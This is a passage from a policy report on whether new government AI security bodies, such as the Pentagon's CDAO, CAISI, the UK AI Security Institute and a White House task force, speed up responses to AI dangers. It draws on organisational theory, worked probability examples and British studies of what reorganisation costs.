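# Do New Government AI Security Agencies Speed Up Response? Evidence on Delay, Procurement and Turf

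## The new AI security bodies and the stages of a government response

Government AI security bodies are offices, centres and task forces that governments have created to deal with fast-moving artificial intelligence. The best documented are in the United States and Britain. Some test frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Others buy AI for the armed forces, and a few exist mainly to make older agencies work together. Officials have often defended these bodies by arguing that they speed up government action. It is less clear whether governments that create them act on AI dangers sooner than they otherwise would have.

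Officials have promised speed from the start. The Pentagon set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 with the main goal of "accelerating the delivery of AI-enabled capabilities", as the law firm Covington (2018) reported. Less than four years later the Pentagon folded the centre into a larger office, and a senior defence official said the aim was "faster and better decision-making", according to FCW's *DOD debuts office to help It 'move faster' on AI* (2022). In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI across the military and the intelligence agencies, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Three such promises in eight years could mean that the earlier bodies fell short, or that advances in AI kept raising the standard for speed, but the announcements alone are not enough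 to tell which.

Response time means the time from the first sign of a new AI capability or danger to the point when a government action changes something outside government, such as when a company holds back a release at official request or a hospital installs a patch that an agency sent it. Meetings, strategies and reports to the President do not count, however useful they are. The Pentagon's AI offices fit this definition poorly because they mostly put AI to use inside the military. Their record still matters because they have to find money, sign contracts and hire people under much the same rules as a body that responds to a danger.

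### Six stages

A response passes through six stages, and a new body can gain or lose time at each.

1. Notice: officials learn that a capability exists. A body in regular contact with developers may hear of it before release, but a company that faces several such bodies may not know which one to call.
2. Assess: specialists work out how dangerous it is. A testing institute with people and tools in place can start at once, unless a second agency insists on repeating the tests.
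3. Decide: someone with authority picks a course of action. A body with a direct line to a minister or president can bypass the offices in between, or it can become one more signature.
4. Fund and buy: the government finds money and signs contracts. A new body with its own budget and looser purchasing rules moves faster here, and one without them has to borrow from older agencies.
5. Staff: the government puts people on the job. A new body may attract specialists who would never apply to an old department, though it may also take them from agencies already doing the work.
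6. Put into effect: the action reaches companies, hospitals or power grids. A body with legal powers or field staff can act by itself, while one without them must persuade an agency that has them.

The stages can overlap, and a government can move quickly through one and stall at the next. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, touches on nearly all of them. To help officials notice new capabilities, it provides for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It also calls for a classified benchmark to assess models' hacking abilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", but must first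 consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks.

The agencies carrying out the order are short of money and staff. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. But the order relies on existing appropriations, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By mid-2026, CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices. The same guide put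 the staff of the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House cyber office that other agencies must consult at nearly every step of the order, at a few dozen people. Forming the clearinghouse within 30 days therefore would not settle how soon patches reach users such as rural hospitals.

### Where the time goes

Organisational latency is the part of response time that comes from hand-offs, clearances, vacancies and unclear authority within government. Similarly, a patient's treatment can be late even when the laboratory was quick, because the test result sat for a week in the tray of a doctor who was on holiday.

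Acquisition inertia is the tendency of public funding and purchasing to follow slow, established procedures even when everyone involved wants speed. For example, a school might need laptops in September but be allowed to order them only in April, from one approved supplier.

A coordination layer is a body or step meant to align other agencies, and decisions must pass through it. It can prevent duplicated work, but agencies may have to wait for the slowest reply. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center began partly as such a layer. Breaking Defense (2018) reported that it oversaw almost all AI work in the armed services and defence agencies, with only projects under $15 million staying under the authority of the service or agency running them. Teams with larger projects had to deal with the Center as well as their own service or agency.

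Turf competition is rivalry between agencies over authority, budget or access. When two agencies claim the same task, it can go undone. Horizon describes a 2026 dispute over who should evaluate frontier models. After the executive order put the NSA at the centre of this work, OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do it.

The start-up period runs from the announcement of a new body to its first useful output. When the Pentagon ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center on 27 June 2018, it aimed to launch the first projects within 90 days, according to Military Times (2018). The centre's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (2019), told a Senate subcommittee the following March that he had been in the job for a little over two months, which means he started about half a year after the founding memo. GovAI's *JAIC* recounts that an advisory board had recommended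 a central AI organisation in October 2016, 20 months before the Pentagon created one. The start-up period excludes those 20 months, although they are part of the total wait for a response.

Setting up a new body delays a government once, whereas a coordination layer can delay every decision. The length of the set-up delay depends a good deal on how the old agency hands over its work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new body needs twelve months to get going and then saves one month on each response. A danger that appears in the first week may have to wait nearly a year if the old agency has already dropped the task, but there is no extra delay if that agency carries on until the new body is ready. By contrast, a consultation that adds two weeks to the first response also adds two weeks to the fiftieth, unless the people involved learn to do it faster.

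### The bodies

Five organisations have the most bearing on the question. Several have changed names, some more than once.

| Body | Founded | Parent | Powers | Successive names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) | June 2018, in its present form February 2022 | US Department of Defense | Sets the department's AI policy; supports shared data and AI platforms | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center; CDAO; Super Intelligence Office (November 2026) |
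| AI Security Center | September 2023 | NSA, part of the US Department of Defense | Works with willing companies to protect models and data centres; helps with evaluations | Unchanged |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | November 2023 | US Department of Commerce | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers | US AI Safety Institute; CAISI (2025); CAISSI (2026) |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests models that developers agree to share | Frontier AI Taskforce; AI Safety Institute; AI Security Institute (2025) |
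| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | White House | Coordinates federal agencies; further powers unspecified at its announcement | Unchanged |

This report uses the names CDAO and CAISI for the whole life of those offices, despite their latest changes of title. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for ordinary AI, and that the Pentagon said existing programmes would continue "uninterrupted" under the new name. The earlier change from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to CDAO was more substantial. Federal News Network (2021) reported that the new office would absorb the centre entirely and take in the Defense Digital Service and the department's chief data office "in one form or another".

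Some of these bodies do the work themselves and others coordinate those who do. CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and the NSA's AI Security Center are operating bodies, whose staff run tests or help companies secure their systems. An operating body adds staff, which helps most when there is a new model to assess, but it needs specialists, computers and often security clearances before it can help. The Super Intelligence Force is a coordinating body, and so for the most part is ONCD. A coordinating body can begin almost at once, but it depends on other people for nearly everything. The Force's leaders report to the President and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It adopted its charter at its first official meeting, eleven days after Trump announced the Force. At the same meeting it agreed to commission a report on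 AI risk from the President's science advisers (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). One of its vice chairs still had to build the system through which AI companies would report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

Coordination speeds up a response when it settles who leads and everyone else accepts the answer, but slows it when it only adds another office to consult. The Pentagon presented CDAO as "an overseer, an expeditor and an enabler" of AI, in the words of Defense News (2022), and an office that reviews other people's projects may well slow the ones it is supposed to speed up. Older offices also had claims to parts of the work. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum on Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* divided it among them and CDAO. The personnel under secretary, for example,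 kept the lead on talent management, and CDAO became an "advocate" for digital staff until it could work out, by June 2022, what larger role to take.

### Why the question is hard to answer

The biggest obstacle to measuring a new body's effect is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. Usually, an existing agency would have been given the same task, and its performance cannot be observed. The US Treasury is a partial example. It had very little to do with AI policy until the spring of 2026. Yet on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent convened the chief executives of the largest banks, Horizon reports. That took no new agency, although Bessent could reach the banks quickly because the Treasury already dealt with them, and a meeting does not fix software vulnerabilities. To prove its value, a new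 body has to outperform an existing agency with the same attention and money, rather than one that nobody had asked to act.

A simple before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of a new security body from the effects of the circumstances in which it was founded. Governments tend to found these bodies when something has just gone wrong or is about to, and at such moments presidents and ministers clear obstacles for everyone. A faster response afterwards may owe more to their attention than to the new organisation. The bias can also run the other way. If governments create new bodies where the old arrangements were failing worst, those bodies inherit the hardest cases and look slow as a result.

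Start-up time is also hard to measure, because officials announce when a body starts but seldom when it first does something useful. CDAO is a good example because its records are unusually complete. The founding memo dates from 8 December 2021, as MeriTalk noted. Under the Department of Defense's *Memorandum on the Initial Operating Capability*, the new post took effect on 1 February 2022, with full operation due by 1 June. The office met both deadlines, and its head, Craig Martell, later gave February 2022 as the founding date in his *Statement for the Record* (2024). Counting from the memo, start-up took 55 days to initial capability or 175 days to full operation. Neither figure measures output, because the Pentagon set these milestones for itself and they describe the state of the office. When CDAO declared its initial capability, the department's chief information officer was still filling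 in as its head.

Much of the remaining evidence is secret. The benchmark in the 2026 executive order is classified, and the Congressional Research Service observed that the agreements giving the Commerce Department access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did not provide for public transparency on the tests. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that after the Pentagon renamed CDAO in November 2026, the office's website listed only two leadership positions, and spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the military's flagship AI platform for command and intelligence. If a tester privately warns a company and the company quietly fixes its model, the public may never find out. A lack of published successes is therefore weak evidence of failure, but it would be just as unwise to credit a body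 with successes that no outsider can check.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence avoids all these difficulties. Theories of organisation explain why a new agency might be fast or slow, and at which stage, but they do not estimate the difference in days. Statistical studies of past reorganisations come closest to a fair comparison because they cover many agencies, though mostly in fields that change more slowly than AI. Simulated crises let observers watch officials make decisions under pressure. However, they are a poor guide to the later stages of a response, because participants do not have to wait for a contract or a security clearance.

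Histories of earlier security bodies follow a single organisation over years or decades and can reveal what caused a delay, though a writer who knows the outcome may see it as inevitable. Official figures on budgeting, purchasing, hiring and security approval measure individual stages directly and indicate the delays a new body will face unless it is exempted from the rules. Auditors see unpublished internal papers, but they look for faults and rarely ask how another agency would have handled the same task.

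The most directly relevant evidence is the record of the AI testing institutes and of the US government's actions in 2026, but it covers the shortest period and some of it is unfinished. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. That period ends in mid-February 2027 if it is counted from the adoption of the force's charter on 15 October 2026.

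## What theories of organisation predict about new agencies

Scholars have argued since the 1960s about whether new organisations work better or worse than old ones. Most wanted to explain why organisations fail, why so many government agencies are weak, or why officials in one office do not learn what officials in another already know, rather than how quickly organisations act. Their theories therefore predict response time only indirectly, and each applies to some of the six stages more than others.

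### The costs of being new

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe gave the classic reason to expect a slow start in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965, reprinted 2000). He coined the phrase "liability of newness" for the tendency of young organisations to fail more often than older ones. Singh and Lumsden (1990) explain his reasoning in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*. People in a new organisation take jobs that nobody has held before, and they spend a lot of time working out who does what. They also have to win clients from established organisations that those clients already know. Stinchcombe wrote that inventing new roles has "high costs in time, worry, conflict, and temporary inefficiency" (quoted in the blog post *Liability of Newness*).

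This carries over to government fairly easily. Staff at a new testing institute have to settle who approves a report and who calls the company when a result looks alarming. An older agency has already settled these questions, even if badly. AI companies may also keep calling the officials they already know. The theory predicts that a new agency will respond slowly at first, then faster as staff learn their jobs and outsiders learn whom to call.

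Most of the evidence concerns businesses. Singh and Lumsden judged that most of it supported Stinchcombe, but they warned that age may be a proxy for other things, such as skill or outside support, and that the pattern differed between kinds of organisation. Some researchers instead found a "liability of adolescence", in which new firms are protected while their initial resources last and the risk of failure peaks afterwards. A government body may be similarly protected while ministers are still paying attention to it.

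Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The Liability of Newness" Revisited*, argued that earlier researchers had missed the most dangerous period for new firms because nearly all of them sampled from registers of firms already operating. They used a survey that screened 31,845 people in the United States in 2005 to find those just starting a business, then recorded the month in which founders took each of 52 kinds of step, from making a plan to earning the first revenue. Early failure was much more common than previous studies had found. Only a few of the founders' initial advantages lowered the risk, but what they did afterwards to raise money, build routines and win recognition mattered a great deal. If new agencies are similar, their founding memos and first budgets are poor predictors of how quickly they will learn to act.

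Conclusions about firms may not apply to agencies, though, because a firm that is too slow runs out of money, while an agency can be slow for decades and keep its budget. The economist Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. Carpenter and Lewis questioned this in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, but in either case an agency can survive without being quick.

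Stinchcombe's definition of an organisation also excludes arrangements made on the spur of the moment for a short-run purpose, such as a candidate's campaign committee. His theory therefore gives no particular reason to expect problems with a crisis team that an existing agency assembles from its own staff for six weeks. Such a team is often the realistic alternative to a new agency.

### Why old agencies are slow to change

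A slow new agency may still be the better choice if the existing agency cannot take up the work at all. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave a reason why an older agency might be unable to in their 1984 article *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*. As Singh and Lumsden recount the argument, organisations in modern societies are more likely to survive if they produce reliable results and can account for what they did. This requires them to reproduce the same structure day after day, which becomes easier with age. The repetition that helps older organisations survive also makes them harder to change.

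Hannan and Freeman defined an organisation as having high inertia when it reorganises much more slowly than conditions around it change. An agency that needs three years to adopt a new testing method may therefore be adaptable enough for bridge safety but far too inert for AI, even if its staff work equally hard in both cases.

By this argument, a new body is the better choice when the danger requires work that existing agencies have never done, such as measuring whether a model can break into a computer network unaided. Some new dangers require only familiar work, which the old agency is better placed to do. For example, getting hospitals to install a patch is much the same job whether a person or an AI model found the flaw.

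As a middle course, governments can reorganise an existing agency. Hannan and Freeman expected this to be risky, because an organisation that changes its core loses its routines and becomes something like a new organisation again. *Resetting the Clock* (1993) tested the idea on 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years and found that organisational change raised the risk of failure immediately. Newspapers are not government departments, but the timing is relevant because any benefit had to come later and make up for the added risk. By Hannan and Freeman's reasoning, the Pentagon took a greater risk in 2022, when it merged several offices into CDAO, than in 2026, when it changed the name.

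Leaders are also likely to underestimate how long such changes take. Hannan and his co-authors (2003) built a formal model in which people cannot see clearly how the parts of their organisation depend on one another. They change one unit, find that others must change too, and spend longer reorganising than they planned. The result is theoretical and gives no estimate of the typical overrun, but it suggests treating an official timetable for a merger as closer to a minimum than to an average.

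### Agencies that rivals want weak

Stinchcombe attributes the clumsiness of new organisations to lack of practice, but some political scientists think that people make new agencies clumsy on purpose. Terry Moe made this argument in a 1989 chapter, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*. He wrote that American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective", according to *Moe*, a page of graduate students' notes on Wikisum that quotes the chapter at length.

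Moe argued that the interest group that wins the fight for a new agency knows its opponents may hold power in a few years. To protect the agency, it asks for detailed legislation that fixes the mandate and procedures, even though looser rules would let the agency work better. The losing side usually has enough votes to demand a compromise, and it asks for rights to present evidence, to appeal and to see decisions justified by "objective" assessments. Each of these gives opponents a chance to delay. Presidents then add their own layer of structure to gain control. One of Moe's examples was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. Labour unions burdened it with awkward devices for forcing it to act, and business secured a fragmented structure.

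The theory predicts that delay will be worst in agencies founded over strong opposition, mostly when they make decisions and try to carry them out. The delay should also last, since Moe thought that choices made at an agency's founding normally endure far longer than later ones. Stinchcombe had already reached a similar view by different reasoning. As Talking About Organizations' *104* recounts, he thought that organisations are shaped by the period in which they were founded and often keep their original form despite efforts to change it. A detailed mandate is a particular handicap in AI, because a legal definition of a dangerous model can be out of date before the agency has finished hiring.

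National security agencies attract fewer interest groups, but older agencies stand to lose from their creation. Amy Zegart argued in *Flawed by Design* that the National Security Council, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA all began with crippling faults. Only the National Security Council overcame them, after several presidents used loopholes in the National Security Act of 1947 to remake its staff. The Joint Chiefs kept an ineffective design for nearly forty years. Three agencies are too few to establish a general rule, but it is informative that the one that recovered was the one presidents could reshape without a new law.

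Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, extended the theory to agencies that politicians create in a crisis. They asked why the President first opposed a Department of Homeland Security and then proposed one far larger than anyone else had suggested. They argued that he did so partly to avoid losing a major battle in Congress and, more importantly, to advance domestic policies unrelated to security. Agencies that moved into the department received new security duties without additional budgets, so they had to take resources from their older work. Perrow (2006), in *The Disaster after 9/11*, also complained of displaced missions. Cohen and her co-authors concluded that the President's plan appeared to have succeeded at the expense of homeland security.

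A president's motives are hard to prove, but the effect on resources does not depend on them. Any agency that takes on AI duties without more staff has to delay some of its work, and in a busy month that may be the AI work.

Presidents can avoid some of the bargaining by creating bodies on their own authority. Howell and Lewis (2002) pointed out that research on presidential control had looked only at existing agencies, although presidents have a great deal of say over which agencies are created and how they are designed. A body that a president sets up by order can start sooner and with fewer built-in obstacles, but it usually has no new money and no powers over companies beyond those in existing law, and the next president can abolish it by order. Executive Order 14409 has the funding weakness, since it relies on existing appropriations.

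One problem with Moe's theory is that almost any awkward feature of an agency can be explained afterwards as sabotage. Haste and honest caution also produce awkward features. An appeal procedure, for example, may slow an agency down but also stop it from ordering a company to withdraw a harmless model. The theory would be more convincing if someone used it to predict, before new agencies opened, which ones would be slow.

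### Reputation and undivided attention

Part of the case for new agencies is that they can eventually become able to act on their own initiative. Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) examines why some American federal departments could do this between 1862 and 1928 and others could not. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture eventually started programmes that politicians had not asked for, while the Department of the Interior, under much the same laws, did not. Carpenter attributes the difference to reputation. Officials in the successful departments showed that they could do something valuable that nobody else could, and they built support among so many different groups that politicians found it politically risky to overrule them.

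Autonomy of this kind should shorten a response at several stages. Other offices are less inclined to repeat the work of an agency they trust, and companies answer its requests. But a new agency has not yet earned any trust. The departments Carpenter studied took decades to earn theirs, though a new agency may gain some sooner by hiring people whom AI developers already respect. Secrecy also makes trust harder to earn, because an agency whose best work is classified can impress only the few people allowed to read it.

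A simpler argument is that staff in a unit with one task have no other work to finish first. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 that when employees are rewarded for results but managers can measure only some of their tasks, they put their effort into those and neglect the rest. Preparing for a rare danger is among the hardest government tasks to measure, because in most years nothing happens whether or not anyone has prepared. An agency that also has thousands of routine cases to close will tend to put it off.

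*Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2012) reports that policymakers overhauled the regulators after the financial crisis, the Gulf oil spill and the nuclear meltdown in Japan because they believed that combining regulation with other roles causes conflict inside an agency and harms its work. Carrigan called this view widely held and thought it needed testing. A plausible objection is that a unit with a single task has to ask other agencies for everything outside that task, so the hand-offs may offset the benefit of its focus. For example, an AI testing team inside a large cyber agency can speak directly to the colleagues who warn power companies, while the same team in a separate institute may first need an agreement on sharing information.

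### When overlap is worth its cost

If a government adds a new body and keeps the old one, the two will overlap. In a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Martin Landau argued that such overlap can protect against failure, though critics call it waste. Engineers build spare parts into machines that must not fail, such as a second braking circuit in a car. Landau reasoned that government offices are also unreliable, and that a government that removes every duplicate for efficiency will fail whenever a single office does.

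Suppose an office has a 70 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous new capability in time. If a second office is equally good and works independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, so the chance that at least one notices rises to 91 per cent. The gain disappears if the second office learns about new models only from the first, or if both rely on the same briefing from the developer. Landau's argument is therefore stronger for a second team with different methods and contacts than for a copy of the first.

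The 91 per cent figure applies if either office can raise the alarm alone. If the government acts only when both agree, the figure drops to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, which is worse than the 70 per cent for a single office. Requiring agreement does reduce false alarms, however. If each office wrongly flags about 10 per cent of harmless models, at least one will flag 19 per cent of them, and both will flag 1 per cent. A government that fears missing a danger more than overreacting should let the offices act separately, at least for mild actions such as taking a closer look.

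Luis Garicano, an economist, and Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, applied similar reasoning to American intelligence in *Intelligence Failures* (2005), written soon after Congress created a Director of National Intelligence. They compared the failure to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 with the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Centralisation looks attractive after a missed attack, because somebody has to put together facts that separate agencies hold, but less so after a false alarm caused by too many analysts accepting the same view. Separate agencies are better placed to preserve dissenting opinions, although rivalry gives them less reason to share what they know.

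For AI, this suggests that two testing bodies are easier to justify than two approving bodies. Duplicate tests still require the developer to support both teams, and they take up the time of scarce specialists.

### What extra clearances cost

Approvals accumulate because each one looks reasonable at the time. Persuasion's *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done* describes how American government has added layers of constraints since the 1960s and given many groups the power to stop what they dislike, a condition it calls "vetocracy", or rule by veto. The same can happen inside government when every office with an interest in AI has to approve a paper before anyone acts on it.

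In another invented case, each office passes a paper without amendment nine times out of ten, and the offices decide independently. The probability that a paper gets through three offices unchanged is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent. With six offices it falls to 53 per cent, so nearly half of all papers come back with changes even though each office amends only one paper in ten.

Suppose that each office takes ten days and that an amended paper has to go round all of them again with the same odds. A paper will then need an average of about 1.4 rounds with three offices and 1.9 with six. If the offices read it one after another, that takes 41 days with three offices and 113 with six, so doubling the number of offices nearly triples the time.

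If all the offices read the paper at the same time, the chance of an amendment stays the same, because each can still object. But a round now lasts ten days however many offices take part, so the averages fall to 14 and 19 days. In practice, some offices reply late and everyone waits for the slowest, so the extra offices still add some delay.

Adding offices need not add delay if they are only consulted. They can comment but cannot send the paper back, and the decision goes ahead when the deadline for comments passes. With a ten-day deadline, consulting six offices takes ten days, the same as consulting three. So counting the offices named in a document can be misleading. Executive Order 14409 names six, but the NSA's director can decide which models the order covers without anyone's consent. Consultation can still become a veto in practice if officials are reluctant to overrule a colleague,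 particularly one who works in the White House.

Real offices' decisions are rarely as independent as the calculation assumes. Offices often object to the same paragraph, and when one amendment satisfies several of them, 53 per cent is too low. They also raise fewer objections the second time round. Turf competition has the opposite effect, since an office that wants the task for itself has a reason to find fault.

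### How many responses repay a slow start

A new body can speed up some stages of a response while adding a clearance and disrupting work during its first year. Whether it saves time overall depends on the size of each effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a response takes 400 days, including 40 days of deciding and 120 days of buying. If a new body halves both stages, it saves 80 days. If it also adds 30 days of clearances, the net saving is 50 days and the response takes 350.

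During its first year, however, the new body slows four responses by 60 days each, a total of 240 days, while staff move desks and officials argue about who is in charge. Each later response is 50 days faster, so it takes five to make up the loss. If four responses begin each year, the fifth of these begins early in year three. It still takes 350 days to finish, so the government would not be ahead until about the end of that year.

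The break-even point is the start-up loss divided by the saving on each later response, and it varies considerably with the assumptions.

| Invented case | Change in each later response | Response that repays the start-up loss |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 days shorter | Fifth |
| Clearances take 60 days instead of 30 | 20 days shorter | Twelfth |
| The body halves deciding but has no effect on buying | 10 days longer | Never |
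| The old agency keeps working, so nothing slows down in the first year | 50 days shorter | No loss to repay |

A body that affects only decisions resembles a coordinating office with direct access to the president but no purchasing powers. It cuts 20 days from deciding but adds 30 days of clearances, so every response takes 10 days longer. Even if decisions took no time at all, a 400-day response would be only 40 days shorter before counting the clearances. The 240 days spent on steps other than deciding and buying stay the same in every version.

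Adding up days also treats every day of delay as equally harmful, though some may do more harm than others. If a dangerous model appears during the start-up year, a 60-day delay could do more harm than five faster responses later would prevent. But a government that expects the worst dangers in five years might accept a bad first year to get a faster system afterwards.

### When theory predicts a gain or a loss

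A new agency is most likely to succeed when the danger requires work no existing agency knows how to do, and when most of the delay comes from steps the new agency can take over. It needs its own money and specialists, and the authority to act after consulting other offices, without needing their consent. The old agency should continue its work until the new one is ready. The new agency must also handle enough responses to make up for the time lost in setting it up. Overlap with an older agency can help in detecting dangers if the two have different sources and either may raise the alarm.

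A new body is more likely to slow response when it coordinates others without removing any existing step, or when it takes a familiar job away from an agency that was doing it well. Strong opposition at the founding adds to the risk, because opponents can write delay into the body's rules. New duties without new staff also add to it. Frequent reorganisation is a separate risk, because a government that rebuilds the same body every two years could go through the start-up delay each time and replace the body before its fifth response.

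The theories disagree most about a body that a president creates by order during a crisis. Creating it this way avoids much of the bargaining that Moe blamed for weak agencies, and it may be very quick while the president takes an interest. Research on honeymoon periods in new businesses suggests that this advantage is temporary. In Carpenter's account, the body would stay quick only if by then its staff had done something that other agencies and companies valued and could not easily get elsewhere.

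## Statistical studies of reorganisation and simulated AI crises

Britain has some of the best records of what a new public body costs, because its prime ministers reorganise so often. They can create, merge and abolish departments before seeking Parliament's approval. According to the National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government* (2010), Britain had created 25 departments since 1980 and already abolished 13 of them. The United States, where Congress has to approve such changes, had created two and kept both.

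Most of the British research covers whole departments rather than bodies like an AI testing institute, but it does quantify the start-up loss.

### What a new department costs

The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, surveyed 51 of the more than 90 reorganisations that took place between May 2005 and June 2009. Together they cost an estimated £780 million, or about £15 million each. Around 85 per cent of the money went on arm's-length bodies, which carry out public tasks without a minister running them day to day. The auditors warned that the estimate was incomplete because departments generally did not set a budget for reorganising, so the costs were mixed in with ordinary spending.

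*Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (Institute for Government, 2010), by Anne White and Patrick Dunleavy, also gives a figure of £15 million, but calculates it differently. It costs the extra staff and buildings that a new team of ministers needs in its first year, which usually means about 130 civil servants. The match is a coincidence, because this figure is the minimum for a new department and the other figure is an average over large and small changes. An AI testing institute has no ministers of its own and avoids most of these costs, but it has to pay for computers and specialists.

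Some mergers cost far more. Creating the Department for Work and Pensions in 2001 cost £173 million, according to *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments* (Johnstone, 2019), an article in the trade magazine Civil Service World. Of that, £140 million went on bringing the salaries of the two old departments into line, but higher pay does not by itself cause delay. The £24 million that the Institute attributed to lost productivity is a better guide to delay.

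The Institute for Government calculated lost productivity by assuming that a fifth of staff become 20 per cent less productive for ten months. For the business and energy department created in 2016, this came to £34 million. Its *Creating and dismantling government departments* adds this to the £15 million of direct costs, but Johnstone's article opens by treating £34 million as the total.

If a fifth of staff lose a fifth of their output, as assumed, the department loses 4 per cent of its work, or about 12 days over ten months. The affected staff each lose two months' work, and a safety assessment that normally takes them 40 days would take 50. The delay to an AI response therefore depends heavily on whether the disruption reaches the few specialists who do the testing or mainly affects other staff, such as those in payroll.

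The Institute described its estimate as conservative, but it is an assumption, and nobody timed officials at work. It also excludes the hours managers spend looking for money. The Institute for Government (2019) pointed out that the Treasury insists reorganisations should cost nothing overall and refuses to provide extra funds. Officials therefore spend time looking for fairly small sums when they could be working on the problem the new department was meant to solve.

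### How long it takes to settle

White and Dunleavy concluded that a new department takes at least two years to settle and three or more to start delivering the expected benefits. They based this on interviews, and drew the timing figures from the coded answers of 18 senior civil servants who had worked on reorganisations between 1979 and 2009. Most of the new or split-off departments had less than four days to prepare. The officials recalled resistance to the change in 81 per cent of cases.

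A department can do useful work long before it has settled, so the two years are not the same as the start-up period. One official recalled a surprise announcement after which staff worked through the weekend and had the department running by Monday morning. But the same senior people then had to run the daily business while designing the new organisation. Staff at a new AI body might likewise produce a first test result within weeks and still be arguing about job descriptions a year later.

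The settling time is also a rough figure, because "settled" has no agreed definition and some of the officials were recalling events from decades earlier. They may also have found it easier to blame a lack of preparation than their own decisions.

Good preparation seems to help. Before the Department for Work and Pensions was formed, a committee of officials ran trials around the country to see how the two old departments could work together. Tony Blair then expanded the other department instead of the one the committee had recommended, but according to Johnstone the preparatory work still helped to resolve many of the predicted problems. The Department of Energy and Climate Change, however, was among the three departments that White and Dunleavy's interviewees praised most, although its team had only one night to prepare in 2008. Officials could see why energy and climate belonged together.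 A clear purpose may make up for much of the haste, though the interviewees were judging the department's success rather than how quickly it acted.

A recent British case directly involves AI. Rishi Sunak set up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023, and it became the parent department of the UK AI Security Institute. Andy Burnham broke DSIT up just over three years later, soon after becoming prime minister, and moved responsibility for AI to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. If White and Dunleavy's estimates are about right, DSIT had been settled for roughly a year and was just reaching the point where benefits could be expected. Dunlop similarly argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the department had finally got through the disruption of being created, and that three departments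 now have to work out their roles afresh.

One argument for the move comes from Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham's approach*, which argues that work touching the whole of government has to be run from the centre with the prime minister's authority. It gives the example of the Department for Exiting the European Union, which struggled because an ordinary department cannot direct its equals. Dunlop implies that this authority is not enough, since the Government Digital Service struggled to modernise public services when it sat in the Cabinet Office. Both may be right about different stages of a response, because a central office can quickly settle arguments between departments, but the departments still have to do the work.

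The National Audit Office recommended a way to avoid much of the start-up loss. For the first two years, most staff would stay in their existing organisations, while ministers got a small support team and new reporting lines. The government would make larger changes only after reviewing how this had worked. For an AI danger, that would mean giving one minister or official clear authority over teams in several agencies without moving the teams. The old agency would also keep working during the change.

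### Reforming the same body again and again

The British studies treat each reorganisation as a separate event. A group at the University of Antwerp has instead studied what happens to public bodies that governments reorganise repeatedly, mostly in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Their work is relevant to AI because several of the new AI bodies have changed name, parent organisation or structure within a few years of their founding.

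Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen (2017), in *More reforms, less innovation?*, combined a database of structural changes since 1980 with a 2013 survey of the heads of 45 Flemish organisations. The heads rated how far innovation, risk taking, experiment and creativity characterised their organisation, and the researchers turned the answers into an index from 0 to 1, which averaged 0.67.

To measure each organisation's history of reform, they gave every change a strength of 1, 2 or 3. A new name or a move to another minister's portfolio counted as 1, a new legal status as 2, and absorbing or losing part of an organisation as 3. They divided the strength by the number of years since the change, squared the result and added up the scores:

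history = sum of (strength ÷ years before 2013)²

Finally, they divided each total by the average across organisations. An increase of one in the resulting score, roughly an average organisation's history of reform, was associated with a tiny fall of 0.0138 in the innovation index. The most heavily reformed organisation had a score of about 16, which implies a fall of 0.22. That would be a large difference, since most organisations were within 0.14 of the average on the index.

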